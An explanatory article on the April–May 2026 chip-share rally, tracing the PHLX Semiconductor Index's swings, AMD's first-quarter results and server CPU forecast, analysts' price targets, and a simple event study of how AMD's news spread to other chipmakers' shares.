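# The May 2026 semiconductor rally and the warnings of a dot-com-style bubble

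## Chip shares before AMD's report of 5 May 2026

Chip companies' share prices began to rise steeply on 31 March 2026, a month into the US-Israeli war on Iran. On 6 May shares in Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), a US designer of processors, rose almost 19% after its quarterly results, and chip shares around the world rose too. That day Jonathan Krinsky, who studies price charts for the US brokerage BTIG, compared the rally with the dot-com bubble, the boom in internet and technology shares that peaked in March 2000. He said the main US chip index could fall by about 25% to 30%.

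AMD's results extended a rally in chip shares that was already five weeks old. By the time the company published them on 5 May, the index had risen by nearly half.

### The index and its weights

That index is the PHLX (Philadelphia) Semiconductor Index, which traders call by its ticker, SOX. It began on 1 December 1993 at a value of 200, according to Nasdaq's *PHLX Semiconductor*. Under the rules in Nasdaq's *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index* (2026), it holds the 30 largest chip companies with shares listed in the United States, including makers of chipmaking equipment. Foreign companies can be included through American depositary receipts, which are certificates that trade in the US and represent shares held abroad.

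A company's weight in the SOX starts from its market value, the share price times the number of shares. Nasdaq then caps the largest company at 12%, the second at 10%, the third at 8% and the rest at 4%, and spreads the excess over the smaller members. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, was the most valuable company in the world in April 2026, yet it made up only a little over a tenth of the index, according to StockCharts' *Semiconductors Explode Higher*. Because of the caps, mid-sized chip companies move the SOX far more than they would move an uncapped index. If a company with a 4% weight rises by 19%, it lifts the SOX by 0.04 × 19%, or 0.76%.

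Nasdaq applies the caps only four times a year. By its calendar, the spring reset took effect on 23 March, a week before the rally began, and the next was in June. Between resets the weights change with share prices, so the shares that rose fastest in April made up a growing part of the index.

Press accounts of the rally often quote exchange-traded funds (ETFs) instead of the SOX, most commonly the iShares Semiconductor ETF (SOXX) and the VanEck Semiconductor ETF (SMH). Their figures are close to those of the SOX but not identical. Despite its similar ticker, SOXX tracks a different index, the NYSE Semiconductor Index (Sumit, 2026, *Semiconductor ETFs Have Never Had a Run Like This*).

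### Processors and memory in an AI data center

The central processing unit (CPU) is the general-purpose processor that runs a computer's programs. In an AI server, it runs the operating system and any ordinary software the AI system uses, fetches and prepares data, and sends work to the other chips. Intel and AMD are the best-known makers.

Graphics processing units (GPUs) do most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models. An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, and using it means multiplying and adding them. A GPU has thousands of small arithmetic units that do this in parallel, while a central processing unit (CPU) has a few dozen or a few hundred more versatile cores. Nvidia leads the GPU market, and AMD sells both GPUs and CPUs.

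Memory chips store the data that processors work on. DRAM, the ordinary working memory, loses its contents when the power goes off, while flash memory, which SanDisk makes, keeps its contents and is used for storage. High-bandwidth memory is stacked DRAM placed right beside the GPU to supply it with data quickly, because a GPU does no useful arithmetic while it waits for data. The US company Micron was one of only three suppliers of high-bandwidth memory when its shares fell in March 2025, according to Reuters' *Chipmaker Micron's shares slump as tepid margin forecast eclipses AI prospects*.

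### Five market terms

Guidance is a company's own forecast of its coming revenue or profit. Investors compare it with the average of analysts' forecasts. If analysts expect revenue of $10 billion and the company forecasts $11 billion, its guidance is 10% above expectations. Guidance can affect the share price more than the results do. Shares of Corning, which makes optical fiber, fell 8.9% on 28 April after it reported earnings above estimates but guidance only in line with them. However, Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026) adds that the shares had already risen a lot, and the whole technology sector fell that day.

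The forward price-earnings ratio is the share price divided by the earnings per share that analysts expect over the next 12 months. A $200 share with expected earnings of $8 has a ratio of 25. If the earnings forecast rises faster than the share price, the ratio falls even as the price rises. Something similar happened to the SOX's plain price-earnings ratio. In the last week of April, StockCharts put that ratio 30% below its late-2025 peak, while the index was at a record.

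On 24 April the SOX closed at 10,514, which was 48% above its 200-day moving average of about 7,100. A moving average is the mean closing price over a fixed number of past trading days, usually 50 or 200. Traders use the gap between the price and this average as a rough gauge of how extreme a rise or fall has become.

Investing.com's *Philadelphia Semiconductor Index (SOX)* shows a high of 8,498.1 before the rally. The index closed at 7,142.33 on 30 March, 16% below that high, which counts as a correction (a fall of at least 10% from a recent high). It then had to gain 19% to get back to 8,498.1.

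### From January to the low of 30 March

Technology shares in general began the year badly. In *半導體股頭部4凶兆已中幾個？* (2026), Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網) recalled that investors moved money out of popular shares in the first weeks of January, and it counted chip shares among the laggards. Prices only partly support this. ConvexTrade's *Semiconductors (SMH) in 2026* (2026) shows the VanEck fund up 8% in January and almost flat in February. Memory makers did even better. *Stock Market Update* shows that at midday on 30 March, after a month of heavy losses, Micron was still up 17.5% for the year and Western Digital, a maker of data storage, was up 49%.

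The war began on 28 February and affected the stock market through oil prices. By 30 March US crude had settled above $102 a barrel, its highest close since July 2022. Higher oil prices raise inflation, which keeps interest rates high. High rates reduce what future profits are worth today, which most hurts companies whose value depends on profits many years away. Before the war, money-market traders had expected two US rate cuts in 2026; by the end of March they expected none, according to *〈美股盤後〉油價續漲 美光重挫近10%領跌科技股*, a market report by 陳 for the Taiwanese financial site Anue.

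Chip shares also faced problems specific to the industry. On 26 March, the day the Nasdaq Composite (a technology-heavy index of shares on the Nasdaq exchange) entered a correction, investors were assessing TurboQuant, a new Google method that lets AI systems work with less memory. Among memory makers, SanDisk fell more than 10% and Micron about 7%. Outside the memory business, AMD lost 7.5% and Applied Materials, which makes chip-production equipment, lost 8.3%, according to 羅 in *〈美股盤後〉川普再延10天轟伊朗電廠*.

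The SOX reached its low on Monday 30 March, when it fell 4.23% to 7,142.33, according to 聯合新聞網's *美股弱勢半導體族群回檔*. Micron fell 9.9%. War news alone cannot account for this, since the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, slipped by only 0.4% and a fund of software shares rose 1%, as *Stock Market Update* noted that evening. Seo Sang-young, an analyst at Mirae Asset Securities in Seoul, pointed instead to falling spot prices for DRAM and to investors rearranging their portfolios at the end of the quarter. In 아시아경제's *또 떨어지네…오늘 얼마나 빠질까* (2026), he also said that the memory makers' own price increases were working against them, because computers and phones had become more expensive and buyers were putting off purchases. The research firm Gartner now expected shipments of both to shrink by 14.8% in 2026, compared with its earlier forecast of 9.2%.

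The SOX was by then back within the range of its closes in the first week of December, 7,020 to 7,295, according to *PHLX Semiconductor (NASDAQSOX)* (2025) in FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database, so it had made no net gain in nearly four months. Chip shares had still held up better than technology as a whole. The VanEck fund was about 3% below its first price of the year, while the Nasdaq Composite was down 10.5%. Private investors had become somewhat less keen to buy shares, and on some days they sold more than they bought, for the first time since 2023.

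### Eighteen rising sessions

Chip shares began to recover the next day. Benzinga's *Tech Stocks Rise On Iran De-Escalation Hopes* (2026) reported that President Trump had hinted he might end the military campaign, and that by Tuesday afternoon the SOX and the Nasdaq Composite were up between 2% and 3%. The SOX rose on every trading day through Friday 24 April. The 18-session winning streak was the longest in its history, and the index gained 47% over that period, or about 2.2% a day compounded.

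About 40% of the points in that 47% gain since 30 March only recovered the fall from the February high, and the rest took the index to new highs. Chauhan and Agarwal of Reuters also reported on 24 April that the SOX was up more than 47% for 2026, so almost all of the year's advance had come in under four weeks.

Hopes of peace explain the start of the rally better than its size. On 28 April US crude settled at $99.95, barely below its level at the March low, and the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for Gulf oil, remained all but closed to shipping. The S&P 500 had nonetheless risen about 12.5% from its 30 March close. Chip shares had risen roughly three times as much, even after two days of losses, so other factors must also have lifted them.

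Some of the gains followed strong company results. Texas Instruments, which makes simpler chips for cars and factories, had its best one-day response to earnings since 2000. Intel's revenue forecast, well above investors' expectations, gave its shares their best day since October 1987 and helped lift the SOX by more than 3% during trading on 24 April. Nvidia gained 26% from its low, a large rise for a company of its size but little more than half the index's gain. Intel was up 75% in a month, and AMD and Marvell, a designer of networking and custom chips, were each up more than 50% since late March. CNA observed in May that money was going into chip companies well beyond Nvidia, which had stood for the AI trade through most of the previous three years.

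The rally's speed was already making some people uneasy. On 27 April the television host Jim Cramer told viewers to sell part of their winning positions. Even after the next day's losses, the SOX was up 37% for April, a monthly gain exceeded only in February 2000, according to IBTimes UK's *Jim Cramer Warns 'Parabolic' Chip Rally Signals Dot-Com Risks*.

### The setback of 28 April

The streak ended on Monday 27 April with a loss of about 1%. No industry news prompted it. But Benzinga's *Michael Burry Just Did Another 'Big Short'* (2026) reported that after Friday's close Burry, the investor famous for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 crisis, had disclosed new bets against chip shares.

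A larger fall followed on Tuesday. Late on Monday the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had missed several of its monthly sales targets in 2026 after its rival Anthropic gained ground among programmers and businesses. ChatGPT had also missed its goal of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to the summary in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). The report mattered for chip shares because OpenAI had committed to enormous spending on computing, including a multibillion-dollar chip deal with AMD, and needed growing revenue or willing investors to pay for it. OpenAI called the story "prime clickbait", according to SiliconANGLE's *Chip stocks drop on report OpenAI missed ChatGPT growth targets* (2026).

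The SOX lost 3.6% that day. Among its members, Arm, which licenses its processor designs to other companies, fell 8%, Applied Materials 6%, AMD 3.4% and Nvidia 1.6%, according to closing figures in Zonebourse's *Wall Street : consolide dans le sillage du SOXX (-3,7%)* (2026). Shares in companies that rent out computing power also fell. RTHK (2026) reported losses of 4.1% for Oracle, which relies on OpenAI for its cloud plans, and 5.8% for CoreWeave.

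It is unclear how much of this was due to OpenAI. IBTimes UK says the winning streak ended with Tuesday's fall, which would suggest that the news was decisive, but the index had already fallen on Monday. Cramer thought prices had risen so far that almost anything could have set off a fall: "A feather could have knocked these stocks down." The index lost about 4.6% over the two days, less than half the 10% fall usually called a correction.

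They did not last either. Schaeffer's *Your Semiconductor Stock Cheat Sheet For May* (2026) reports that the SOX was back at its level of the previous week by Thursday 30 April and held there on Friday. In early May it reached a new high of 10,690.5, after a previous close of 10,595.3, according to Investing.com's *Philadelphia Semiconductor Index (SOX)*. That close was 48% above the low of 30 March. On the eve of the results, AMD's shares were trading at around $345, a price that already assumed a good deal of growth.

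## What AMD reported and forecast

AMD published its first-quarter results on Tuesday 5 May, after the US stock market closed. AMD (2026) reported revenue of $10.253 billion, 38% more than a year before, and adjusted earnings of $1.37 a share, up 43%. It forecast second-quarter revenue of $11.2 billion, plus or minus $300 million.

Adjusted earnings leave out certain costs. Under standard US accounting rules, AMD earned $0.84 a share. Most of the difference comes from paying employees in shares, which cost 30 cents a share, and from gradually writing off technology and other intangible assets from companies it had bought, which cost 33 cents. Analysts forecast the adjusted figure, so comparisons with expectations use it.

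### Results against expectations

On average, analysts had expected adjusted earnings of $1.29 a share on revenue of $9.92 billion, according to Constellation Research's *AMD continues to ride EPYC, GPU data center waves* (2026). AllMind AI's *AMD shares soar 17% on AI data center demand boom, rating upgrades*, a machine-written news summary, gives slightly lower averages of $1.27 and $9.85 billion, probably because data firms poll different analysts. AMD's revenue was 3% to 4% above these forecasts, and its adjusted earnings were 6% to 8% above. For the second quarter, analysts had expected revenue of about $10.5 billion. AMD's guidance was about 7% higher, and even the bottom of its range, $10.9 billion, was above the average forecast.

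A share price already reflects the earnings investors expect, so it moves when results differ from those expectations. Suppose investors pay $100 a share for a company they expect to earn $5 a share. If it earns $5, they have no reason to change the price they pay, even if $5 is a record. If it earns $5.50 and they raise their estimates for all later years by the same 10%, the share is worth about $110.

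Investors may also expect better results than analysts' published forecasts, and AMD's shares have fallen several times after good results. In November 2025 the company beat forecasts for revenue and profit, with revenue up 36%, but its shares fell in late trading because its margin guidance disappointed investors, as SiliconANGLE's *AMD’s revenue and profit jump again, but stock falls as margins disappoint* (2025) reported. Morgan Stanley's analysts made AMD their favored pick about three months before the May report. The CPU quarter was as strong as they had predicted, but the shares fell anyway, and the analysts later called their timing "badly off", according to Mahoning Matters' *Morgan Stanley drops massive AMD stock price target after earnings*. In August 2026 the shares fell 7% after hours even though revenue had grown 50%, as GamesBeat's *AMD CEO says data center revenue more than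 doubled year-over-year* noted.

### Declines from the previous quarter

AMD's revenue slipped from $10.270 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $10.253 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and adjusted earnings fell 10%, from $1.53 a share to $1.37. Part of the decline was seasonal. Sales of PC and gaming chips fell 9% from the previous quarter, which AMD described as normal for the time of year.

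Seasonality does not as easily explain the results of the data center business, which AMD now calls the main source of its growth. Data center revenue rose 7% from the previous quarter to $5.775 billion, but the business's operating income (profit before interest and tax) fell 9% to $1.599 billion, according to the slides AMD (2026) filed with the results. Across the company, adjusted gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products, fell from 57% to 55%, while adjusted operating expenses rose 5%.

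Sales of AMD's AI accelerators, its Instinct GPUs, also fell from the previous quarter. On a conference call that evening, the chief executive, Lisa Su, said that these sales were "down modestly" because AMD had sold less to China (AMD, 2026). AMD had sold about $390 million worth of accelerators in China in the fourth quarter, and Stacy Rasgon of the research firm Bernstein asked whether sales elsewhere had grown. Jean Hu, the finance chief, replied only that first-quarter sales to China were "not material".

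If nearly all of that $390 million disappeared and total accelerator sales fell by less, sales elsewhere must have risen. But AMD did not put a number on "modestly", so the size of any increase is unknown. Accelerator sales were up from a year earlier by what Su called a significant double-digit percentage.

AMD also expected its consumer business to weaken in the second half of the year because memory had become so expensive. It planned for lower PC shipments and for gaming revenue more than 20% below the first half's. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *AMD posts record first-quarter results, driven by skyrocketing data center CPU demand* places the decline in the second quarter, but AMD forecast modest growth in PC and gaming chips together for that quarter.

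### The server CPU forecast

AMD's shares rose almost a fifth on Wednesday, from Tuesday's close of $355.26. The company had about 1.63 billion shares, so the rise added roughly $110 billion to its market value. AMD had beaten the first-quarter forecasts by a few percent but had earned less than in the quarter before. Its first-quarter revenue and second-quarter guidance together exceeded forecasts by about $1 billion. These figures don't obviously justify such a large rise, so investors must also have raised their estimates for much later years, or become willing to pay more for the same earnings.

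On the call, Su said she expected the market for server CPUs, the processors in data center computers, to grow by more than 35% a year, to over $120 billion in 2030. In November 2025, AMD had forecast growth of about 18% a year, to about $60 billion. Both forecasts cover sales by all makers, including Intel.

The growth rate and the end figure both slightly less than doubled, which is something of a coincidence because growth compounds. Bank of America put the market at $27 billion in 2025, so five years of growth at a rate *g* would bring it to 27 × (1 + *g*)⁵ billion dollars. At 18% the multiplier is 1.18⁵, or 2.29, and at 35% it is 1.35⁵, or 4.48.

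| Year | Market at 18% a year ($ billion) | Market at 35% a year ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| 2026 | 31.9 | 36.5 |
| 2027 | 37.6 | 49.2 |
| 2028 | 44.4 | 66.4 |
| 2029 | 52.3 | 89.7 |
| 2030 | 61.8 | 121.1 |

The two paths diverge mostly in the later years. They are less than $5 billion apart for the whole industry in 2026, and more than a third of the final $59 billion gap opens in 2030 alone. Investors who valued AMD more highly because of this forecast were therefore paying mainly for sales several years away.

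AMD also aims for more than half of this market. Half would be $60 billion a year under its new forecast of $120 billion, compared with $30 billion under its previous forecast of $60 billion for the whole industry.

Joshua Buchalter of the brokerage TD Cowen asked how the forecast could double so soon after AMD had made it. Su answered that customers had given AMD longer-term forecasts of their needs, and that the company had also analyzed the work its processors would do. She expected sales of ordinary server CPUs to grow by a low double-digit percentage a year. She expected most of the increase to come from processors for AI agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks.

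AMD has an obvious interest in a high number, and outsiders cannot check its customers' forecasts. Su also described supply as tight, and buyers who fear a shortage have a reason to overstate their needs. But AMD could point to actual sales. Its server CPU revenue had grown by more than 50% in a year, and it forecast growth of more than 70% for the second quarter. When Timothy Arcuri of UBS asked how much of this came from higher prices, Su said that AMD was mostly shipping more chips, and that price increases mainly helped to cover rising costs. This makes the growth better evidence of demand, because gains from shortage prices could disappear when the shortage ends.

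Earlier in 2026, Bank of America's forecast had been close to AMD's old one. The bank expected the CPU market to reach $60 billion by 2030, CNBC reported, which is growth of about 17% a year from $27 billion. It then raised its estimate repeatedly. In May it raised the figure from $80 billion to $110 billion, according to Miami Herald's *Bank of America raises AMD stock price target*. On 11 June it raised it from $125 billion to more than $170 billion, according to Invezz's *Nvidia, AMD, Arm stocks rally as BofA sees $170B agentic AI opportunity* (2026). By August the estimate had reached $210.6 billion, according to Webull's *Everyone Is Chasing Nvidia*.

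Faster growth accounts for only part of these increases. In June the bank assumed growth of about 37% a year from 2025, so its estimate of $170 billion for 2030 implies a market of about $35 billion in 2025, well above its earlier figure of $27 billion. In August it assumed growth of about 36% a year from 2026, which implies sales of roughly $62 billion in 2026. If the bank was still counting the same products, it now expected about as much in 2026 as it had expected for 2030 only months before.

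Bernstein also raised its 2030 forecast in June, from $137 billion to $223 billion, according to the Miami Herald. In July, slides from AMD (2026) showed the market growing from about $26 billion in 2025 to about $220 billion in 2030, or more than 50% a year. Su repeated that forecast on the August earnings call, according to CRN's *AMD Q2 Earnings*.

AMD's server sales more than doubled in the third quarter, beating its May forecast of more than 80% growth, according to Infobae's *AMD prevé ingresos de 17.000 millones de dólares en el cuarto trimestre* (2026). AMD expects them to double again in 2027. If it is taking market share from Intel, however, its sales are growing faster than the market as a whole. Bank of America's estimate for 2030 more than tripled within a year, and an estimate that changes that much is an unreliable basis for valuing a company, even when every revision is upward.

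### Upgrades and price targets

Brokers upgraded AMD's shares overnight. A broker's analyst usually gives a share a rating, such as buy or neutral, and a price target, which is the price the analyst expects in about 12 months. Goldman Sachs raised its rating from neutral to buy and its target from $240 to $450, according to Mahoning Matters' *Goldman Sachs upgrades AMD stock, doubles price target after strong earnings report*. Bernstein, whose analyst had pressed AMD about China the evening before, raised its rating from market perform to outperform and its target from $265 to $525. Seaport also upgraded the shares, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Wall Street Just Piled Into AMD* (2026).

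Goldman's case was that AI agents would increase demand for CPUs and that AMD would be a major beneficiary because its chips, like Intel's, use the x86 instruction set, according to Stocktwits' *AMD Rallies Premarket After Blowout Results*. An instruction set is the basic list of commands that a processor understands. Raghunath (2026) explained in *Goldman Sachs Resets AMD Stock Price Target in 2026* that companies already run most of their software on x86 machines, and moving it to processors with another instruction set takes work.

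Goldman now expected AMD's server CPU revenue to reach $21.1 billion by the end of 2027, which AllMind AI's *AMD gets a big upgrade from Goldman Sachs following a blowout earnings* puts at 24% above the average forecast. If the market grew at a steady 35% a year, that revenue would be about 43% of all server CPU sales in 2027. At the old rate of 18%, it would be 56%, more than AMD's long-term goal implies. Goldman's estimate would therefore be hard to reach unless the market grew about as fast as AMD now forecast.

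24/7 Wall St. reported that all of that day's changes rested on the same reasoning, that AI agents were doubling the server CPU market open to AMD. Bernstein broadly agreed. In June it wrote of a "CPU renaissance" and argued that AI systems would need more general-purpose computing around their accelerators.

The new targets were partly catching up with AMD's share price. Goldman's old target of $240 was about a third below the closing price on 5 May, and Bernstein's was a quarter below. Goldman's new target was 27% above that close but only about 7% above the price on 6 May. Two days later, on Friday 8 May, the shares stood at $455, already above the price Goldman expected in a year.

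Later in May, Bank of America raised its price target for AMD from $450 to $500, or 42 times its estimate of AMD's adjusted earnings per share for 2027. That estimate must have been about $11.90, more than double what AMD would earn per share in a year at its first-quarter rate. Such targets depend heavily on guesses about both earnings and the right multiple. With the same earnings and a multiple of 30, the target would have been $357, almost exactly the share price before the results.

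Analysts disagreed widely on what AMD was worth, with price targets ranging from $248 at Citigroup to $530 at KeyBanc, according to Mahoning Matters. RBC raised its target from $325 to $400 but kept a neutral rating. It saw a risk in server CPUs, where Goldman saw an advantage, because Arm, whose designs use a different instruction set, was becoming a stronger competitor. When analysts raised this on the call, Su answered that large cloud companies would use both kinds of CPU because different tasks suit different processors.

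RBC also had a reservation about GPUs. It thought any further outperformance would depend largely on AMD's next generation of AI accelerators and on Helios, the complete server rack built around them, according to MT Newswires' *Advanced Micro Devices CPU Momentum Strong, GPU Upside Key for Outperformance* (2026). AMD planned to ship the first of these in the third quarter and did not expect large volumes until the fourth.

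## How the rise spread to other chip shares on 6 May

Investors in Seoul could act on AMD's results half a day before New York's next regular session. Samsung Electronics, the world's largest memory maker, rose 14.4% to a record close on Wednesday 6 May, taking its market value past $1 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Samsung hits US$1 trillion market value on AI chip boom* (2026). TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, was the only other Asian company to have reached that value. 서울신문's *‘27만전자’ 돌파…코스피 단숨에 7400 넘었다* (2026) put Samsung's value at about $1.07 trillion at 1 pm in Seoul, midnight in New York.

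Samsung's investors had therefore seen only AMD's after-hours rise, which CNA's *S Korea's KOSPI breaks 7,000 as AI chip rally lifts Samsung* (2026) put at 12%, and not the 19% rise that came later. The Seoul exchange had been closed on Tuesday for a public holiday, so they also had that day's 4.2% rise in the SOX in New York to react to. Anue also reported that Apple had approached both Intel and Samsung about making the main chips for its devices. Samsung's 14.4% rise combines the effects of all this, and the price alone doesn't show how much of it AMD caused.

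The rise in Seoul was also narrow. The KOSPI, South Korea's main share index, passed 7,000 for the first time, but CNA counted 666 falling shares and only 206 rising ones.

### Closing prices in New York

The SOX gained 492.18 points, or 4.48%, and closed at 11,472.75, according to 聯合新聞網. The close was a record and left the index up 62% for 2026 and 61% above its 30 March low.

| | Main business | Close on 6 May | Change |
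|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | Servers | $34.65 | +24.5% |
| AMD | CPUs and GPUs | $421.47 | +18.6% |
| Arm | Processor designs | $237.30 | +13.6% |
| Nvidia | GPUs | $207.66 | +5.7% |
| Intel | CPUs | $113.01 | +4.5% |
| Qualcomm | Phone chips | $192.57 | +3.2% |

Most of these prices come from *Stock Market Update*, and Qualcomm's comes from YCharts' *QUALCOMM, Inc. (QCOM)* (2026). Twelve Data's *Historical data* (2026) has the same closing price for Qualcomm but shows a fall of 1.34%, because it compares the close with that morning's opening price, which was 4.6% above Tuesday's close. Intel also slipped from an earlier gain, which insider.gr (2026) reported as more than 6%.

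Intel shares touched $132.75 on Monday 11 May, their highest price of the rally to that point, according to finanzen.at's *Aktien von AMD, Intel und Co. mit Verlusten* (2026). That was 17% above their close on 6 May.

Some members of the SOX fell. Skyworks and Qorvo, which make radio chips for phones, were down 11.6% and 7.2% shortly after the opening, according to Anue. Broadcom, one of the largest members, was down 3.3% at one point in the session, according to wallstreetONLINE's *Aktien mit extremer Performance im US Tech 100 am 06.05.2026* (2026). At the same point, the New York-listed shares of ASML, a Dutch company that makes machines for printing chips, were up 6.3%. All these figures are from during the session, and the closing prices may have differed.

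Chip shares were already rising quickly before AMD's results, and Wednesday's rise was not exceptional for that week. On Tuesday, before AMD reported, the SOX had closed at a record 10,980.58, according to 聯合新聞網's *美股收盤／三指數創歷史新高 費半狂飆逾4% AI讓晶片股超火熱* (2026). The index beat the S&P 500 by 3.4 percentage points that day and by 3.0 points on Wednesday.

### Why one company's results move another's shares

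Economists call this effect information transfer. When a company publishes results, investors also learn about the customers, costs and prices it shares with other companies. George Foster found in *Intra-Industry Information Transfers Associated with Earnings Releases* (1981) that when one company reported earnings, the shares of others in its industry tended to move in the same direction as its own.

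Good news for a company can lower its rivals' shares if the company is winning customers from them. Larry Lang and René Stulz studied the effect of bad news in *Contagion and Competitive Intra-Industry Effects of Bankruptcy Announcements* (1992). When a large company went bankrupt, its competitors' shares fell by about 1% on average, because investors took the failure as a bad sign for the whole industry. But in industries with few competitors and little debt, competitors' shares rose because those companies stood to gain the failed company's customers.

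Few companies compete in server CPUs, so AMD's success could plausibly have hurt Intel. AMD wanted more than half of the market, and much of that would have to come from Intel. But AMD had also just doubled its forecast for the size of the whole market in 2030. If the new forecast was right, AMD's rivals would be worse off than with half of the market previously forecast only if AMD took more than three quarters. Those rivals include companies that use Arm's designs, so Intel would not get all of the remainder.

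Intel's shares rose, which suggests that investors cared more about the larger market than about lost market share. Arm's shares rose three times as much, which supports this interpretation because processors based on Arm's designs also compete with AMD's.

On 24 April the rise had spread the other way, from Intel to AMD. Intel rose 23.6% after its results and AMD rose 13.9%, according to 羅's *英特爾財報點火 輝達創新高 市值重返5兆美元大關*. AMD's gain that day was 59% as large as Intel's. On 6 May Intel's gain was only 24% as large as AMD's, although the SOX rose by almost the same amount on both days.

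The difference has several possible explanations, all of which fit the share prices. Intel had already told investors in April that demand for server CPUs was strong, so AMD's report contained less news about the industry. Intel's shares had also jumped 13% on Tuesday after the report about Apple, and some holders may have been ready to sell. Or investors may have thought AMD was taking customers from Intel.

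Strong orders at two rival chipmakers can also lead investors to overestimate demand. The strategist Peter Boockvar, quoted by NDTV Profit, wondered that day how many recent chip orders were double or triple orders, especially as suppliers in Taiwan and South Korea faced shortages of energy and helium. For example, a cloud company that needs 100,000 processors might order that many from both AMD and Intel, planning to cancel whichever order is slower to arrive. Both makers would then report strong demand, and investors would think each report confirmed the other, even though half of the orders would never become sales.

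Even without double orders, investors can overreact to a rival's results. Jacob Thomas and Frank Zhang (2008), in *Overreaction to Intra-Industry Information Transfers?*, found that when a company's shares rose on the results of a rival that reported earlier in the quarter, they tended to lose some of that gain when the company reported its own results. Arm was in this position on 6 May, since it was due to report that evening.

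### The Iran news and other causes

Besides AMD's results, the day's news included a report, citing sources, that the United States and Iran were close to agreeing on a one-page memorandum to end the war. The memorandum would leave harder questions, such as Iran's nuclear program, for later. Brent crude, the international oil benchmark, fell about 8% to $101 a barrel, according to The Straits Times' *S&P 500 and Nasdaq notch records; AMD results spark AI stock rally* (2026). Cheaper oil eased worries about inflation, and the yield on 10-year US government bonds fell by 0.06 percentage points to 4.36%.

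Nine of the S&P 500's eleven sectors rose. Industrial and technology companies each gained 2.6%, while energy companies lost 4.1%. A version of the S&P 500 that gives every company the same weight also closed at a record, NDTV Profit reported, so the gains went far beyond the largest technology companies.

Comparing chip shares with software shares helps separate the effect of the Iran news from that of the AI news. Lower interest rates should help both kinds of company for much the same reason, but a large fund of software shares fell 0.6% that day while the SOX rose 4.5%. Unless something else was holding software back, hopes of peace cannot explain most of that gap.

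The timing also points to AMD's results as a cause. Arm rose more than 8% and Intel almost 5% in after-hours trading on Tuesday, following AMD's report, according to Anue. Intel finished Wednesday up 4.5%, so a full day of further news from Iran added nothing to its gain. Some Iran news may have affected the after-hours trading too, because President Trump's decision to pause naval escorts in the Strait of Hormuz, citing progress toward a deal, was already known by Wednesday morning in Asia. But all the Iran news together lifted the broad market by no more than about 1.5%, so this decision alone is unlikely to have raised Intel by almost 5% overnight.

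Several companies had news of their own:

- Super Micro, which had the largest gain in the table, forecast higher revenue and profit than analysts expected. Its shares were already up almost 20% on Tuesday evening.
- Nvidia announced a partnership with Corning, whose shares rose 12%.
- Anthropic planned to spend about $200 billion with Google over five years, according to a report in The Information. This was further evidence of demand for AI computing, and it had nothing to do with AMD.

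Headlines that credited AMD with the whole sector's rise therefore overstated its part, most clearly for Super Micro.

### A simple event study

Researchers use event studies to estimate how much of a share's move came from a particular piece of news. They first work out how much the share would normally have moved, given what the market did, and then subtract that from its actual return. What remains is the abnormal return:

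abnormal return = share's return − (*β* × market's return)

Here *β* (beta) is the share's sensitivity to the market. A share with a beta of 1.5 rises by 1.5% on average when the market rises by 1%. Researchers normally estimate beta from several months of returns before the event.

Google Finance's *Qualcomm Inc* (2026) gave Qualcomm a beta of 1.67 in late September. A beta from before May would be better, but this one is adequate for an illustration. The S&P 500 rose 1.46% on 6 May, so Qualcomm's expected return was 1.67 × 1.46%, or 2.44%. Its actual return was 3.23%, so its abnormal return was 0.79%.

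Qualcomm's abnormal return of less than 1% could easily be chance, because its closing price moved by an average of 5.7% a day, up or down, between 5 May and 2 June. These figures are therefore not good evidence that AMD's results lifted Qualcomm's shares.

The table below shows the results for the other companies with a beta of 1 (average sensitivity) and a beta of 2 (high sensitivity).

| | Actual return | Abnormal return if *β* = 1 | Abnormal return if *β* = 2 |
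|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | 24.5% | 23.1% | 21.6% |
| AMD | 18.6% | 17.2% | 15.7% |
| Arm | 13.6% | 12.2% | 10.7% |
| Nvidia | 5.7% | 4.2% | 2.8% |
| Intel | 4.5% | 3.0% | 1.6% |

The choice of beta matters a great deal for Intel but hardly at all for AMD and Arm, whose gains were far too large for the market to explain. Intel's abnormal return was about 2% or 3%, and the share had risen 13% the day before and 24% in one day in April, so a formal test on the daily returns would probably not distinguish the gain from its usual movements. The after-hours trading on Tuesday is better evidence that AMD's results helped Intel, because it covers only a few hours and much less other news.

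An event study measures only the returns over a chosen period, so it cannot separate the effects of two pieces of news that arrived together. Super Micro's abnormal return of more than 20% therefore reflects the reaction to both AMD's results and its own.

### AMD's direct contribution to the SOX

AMD also lifted the SOX directly, as one of its members. The Invesco fund that tracks the index had 5.33% of its money in AMD on 24 April, according to Stock Analysis' *Invesco PHLX Semiconductor ETF (SOXQ)* (2026). If the weight was about the same on 5 May, AMD contributed 0.99 percentage points (0.0533 × 18.64%) to the index's 4.48% gain. That is 22% of the gain, or about 109 of the 492 points. A weight of 6% would raise the contribution only to 1.1 percentage points.

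Intel's weight in the index rose from 5.55% to about 7% between 24 April and 5 May, because its shares rose 31% while the index rose 4%. At that weight, Intel contributed about 0.3 points to the index's gain on 6 May, and Nvidia contributed a little under 0.6 points. The other 27 companies together contributed the remaining 2.6 points, more than half of the day's gain.

Excluding AMD, the index rose by about 3.7%. Part of this was the general rise in share prices. With a beta of 1, the market accounts for 1.5 points, leaving 2.2 points for news about chips and AI. With a beta of 2, the market accounts for 2.9 points, leaving 0.8.

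These estimates probably attribute too much of the shares' rise to the market, because the S&P 500 contains many chip shares. Chip companies had accounted for more than a third of the index's recovery from the year's low, according to Gulf News' *S&P 500, Nasdaq end at records on hopes for US-Iran peace deal* (2026). AMD's results lifted the S&P 500 as well as AMD, Nvidia and Intel, so the event study subtracted part of the effect it was meant to measure. For example, if the S&P 500 would have risen only 1.2% without AMD's news, a calculation with a beta of 2 would subtract about half a percentage point too much from each share's rise.

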